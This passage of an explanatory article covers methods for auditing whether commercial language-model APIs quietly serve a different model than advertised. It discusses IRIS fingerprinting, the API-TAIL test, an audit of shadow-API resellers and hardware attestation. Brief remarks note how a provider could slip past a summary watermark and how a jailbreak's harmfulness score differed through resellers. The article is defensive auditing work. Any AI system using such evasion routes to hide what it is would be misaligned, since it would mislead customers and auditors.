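But the auditor still has to recognise that answer. Suppose half of the substitute's answers look unusual for the claimed model, and so do 2% of the claimed model's own answers. Even an honest service then has a 70% chance of giving at least one unusual answer in 60, so one is not enough evidence. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the auditor should flag the service only if four or more answers look unusual. The dishonest service gives unusual answers at a rate of

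0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%,

so the chance of getting at least four in 60 is only 27%. With 400 requests, the threshold rises to 14 unusual answers and the test's power to about 84%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, tried to make a substitute model's answers easier to recognise. An auditor using their method, IRIS, asks the service for output such as eight random digits. Models are bad at producing random output, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, such as by favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. A classifier trained on answers from known models measures how typical each reply is of the claimed model. The auditor works out in advance how many requests the test will need.

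On 17 models, the researchers estimated that IRIS needs about 64 requests for a substitution rate of 5%, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. With that many requests, for a typical pair of models, IRIS would rate a batch from a dishonest service as more suspicious than one from an honest service 95% of the time. This is an easier standard than the one in the example. A real auditor usually has only one batch and must decide whether to flag it.

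In a test of that decision, with 80 requests and a substitution rate of 30%, IRIS had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs whose habits differed enough. The other 54 included closely related models, an obvious choice for a provider that wants a cheap substitute with a similar style. When the researchers removed the substitute from the set of known models, the power was 78%, so the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which model the provider might use.

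The number of requests an auditor needs to detect substitution depends on how often the claimed model itself gives unusual answers. Halving the substitution rate doubles the number needed if the model almost never gives such answers, as in the estimates above, but quadruples it if the model often does. In the second case, the auditor has to detect a small increase in answers that are already common.

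Changes in temperature mostly did not affect IRIS's results, but other differences did. When the researchers tested one open model served by several companies, IRIS distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs of companies. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the software that runs the model, so every company may have been serving the model it advertised.

### Allowing for honest differences

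*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate honest changes to a service's settings. It relies on the fact that such a change tends to shift all of the service's answers together, whereas a substitute model adds a few that are individually out of place.

The auditor first measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. A token's surprise *s* is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. For every position in the answer, the auditor also calculates the average surprise *H* and the variance *σ*² that the claimed model's own choices would have. The score of the whole answer is

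*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²).

An ordinary answer from the claimed model scores near zero if the auditor has assumed the right temperature. The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so they choose the one that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero in total. They then count the answers that still score above 3.

To decide how many high-scoring answers should trigger a flag, the researchers ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. They set the threshold high enough that no combination would cause a false alarm in more than about 5% of audits. For typical user requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, the auditor flags the service if more than 5 of 200 answers score above 3. If the service substituted another model 5% of the time, about 10 of the 200 answers would come from the substitute, and most of those would have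 to score above 3 to trigger a flag.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary commercial endpoints (addresses to which developers send requests) that served Qwen or Google's Gemma, and assumed that each one served the model it claimed to. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then mixed real answers from other models into the claimed model's answers. The table shows how often the test detected this mixing for Qwen3.8-27B with typical user requests.

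| Substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 5% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

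The bottom two rows are for the same substitute model from two sources. Sending more requests improved detection for one source but not the other, so failing to detect a substitution is weak evidence that a provider hasn't gone back to an older version. Across all the study's models and request types, the test with 200 requests had at least 69% power to detect a 10% substitution rate in 13 of 16 cases. Two older statistical tests, held to the same false-alarm standard, detected none of the main substitutes at the 10% substitution rate.

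The results also depend on which settings the auditor counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of those settings, they wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits that used short answers. Another service, which they had excluded from the 26, disclosed that it added its own hidden instructions. It failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who finds a difference should therefore ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of substitution.

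One audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes at most about eight minutes on one specialised chip, so a customer could repeat it every day. But it requires the claimed model's weights, and because it tests a batch of new answers, it can't show which model wrote a particular discharge summary last March.

### What an audit of resellers found

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an audit of these shadow APIs, which often serve countries where the models' developers don't offer access. The researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences, looking only at papers with published code. Of 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and identified 17 services, used in 187 papers.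 Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

The researchers examined three of the services in depth, testing eight models on each. They fingerprinted each model by sending it chosen questions and matching the replies to a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model unusually poorly. On two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

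These failures are too numerous to be chance errors. In tests on services the researchers had built, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini. Saving money is unlikely to explain those four, and some may be fingerprinting errors.

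Performance also differed from the official services, though not always where the fingerprints did:

- On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% on average through the three resellers. All three endpoints nevertheless matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. On graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen 42.9%, so that test alone would hardly have revealed a swap. On competition mathematics, the scores were 14.4% and 3.3%.
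- With one method of getting around safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and less than 0.7 through the resellers. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the danger.

The medical result shows that a service identified as running the right model can still perform worse than the customer expects. Something else in the service may have lowered the score, but the researchers couldn't determine what. They also caution that a mismatch doesn't prove intent to deceive, and that their findings about identity and performance don't extend to the other 14 services. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the 187 papers reported wrong results, but their authors have good reason to repeat the work through an official API.

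### Proof that needs the provider's help

Outside tests would be easier if providers cooperated. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a mark in the short summaries of reasoning that some services display beside an answer. A trusted auditor secretly assigns each model a set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The auditor later counts how often the words appear in a published summary. The auditor needs no access to the provider's systems during this count and can apply it to summaries that already exist.

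The mark shows only which model wrote the summary, so a provider could pass the test by having a different model write the answer and the advertised model summarise it. Thorough rewriting can also weaken the mark.

Hardware attestation can show which model produced a particular answer. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or the model's weights, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user compares this hash with a published one. If the two match, and the signature is tied to the user's own connection or answer, the user knows that the published software and model handled the request. Without that tie, a provider could display a valid signature from one server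 while answering from another.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 3 8B, a small model that fits on one chip.

| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token, one request | 65 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds | 9% longer |
| Delay before the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 milliseconds | 79 milliseconds | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
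| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

A busy provider probably cares most about the last row, because it charges by the token and serves many people at once. The figures may differ for large models that run on many chips. A purely mathematical alternative can prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the weights, but it still takes far more computation for large models.

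The larger obstacle is that providers have to take part. They would need suitable chips, software that outsiders can inspect and a trustworthy way to publish the hashes. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. With a closed model, a matching hash shows only that the weights are the ones the provider registered under that name. This is still useful if an evaluator has tested the registered weights, because the test results then apply to the model that answered.

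Attestation can't show why the router chose a model. A signature may prove that model B wrote an answer, but the signature would be the same whether the router was avoiding an overloaded server, responding to a safety classifier or saving money. The provider could run the router in a protected area too, and the signature would then identify the program that made the choice. But that program relies on outside information, such as a message that model A is overloaded, and the hardware can't check whether the message is true. In the case of the missed drug interaction, attestation could prove that B wrote the summary, but the hospital would still need the vendor's server load records to find out whether A was overloaded that evening.
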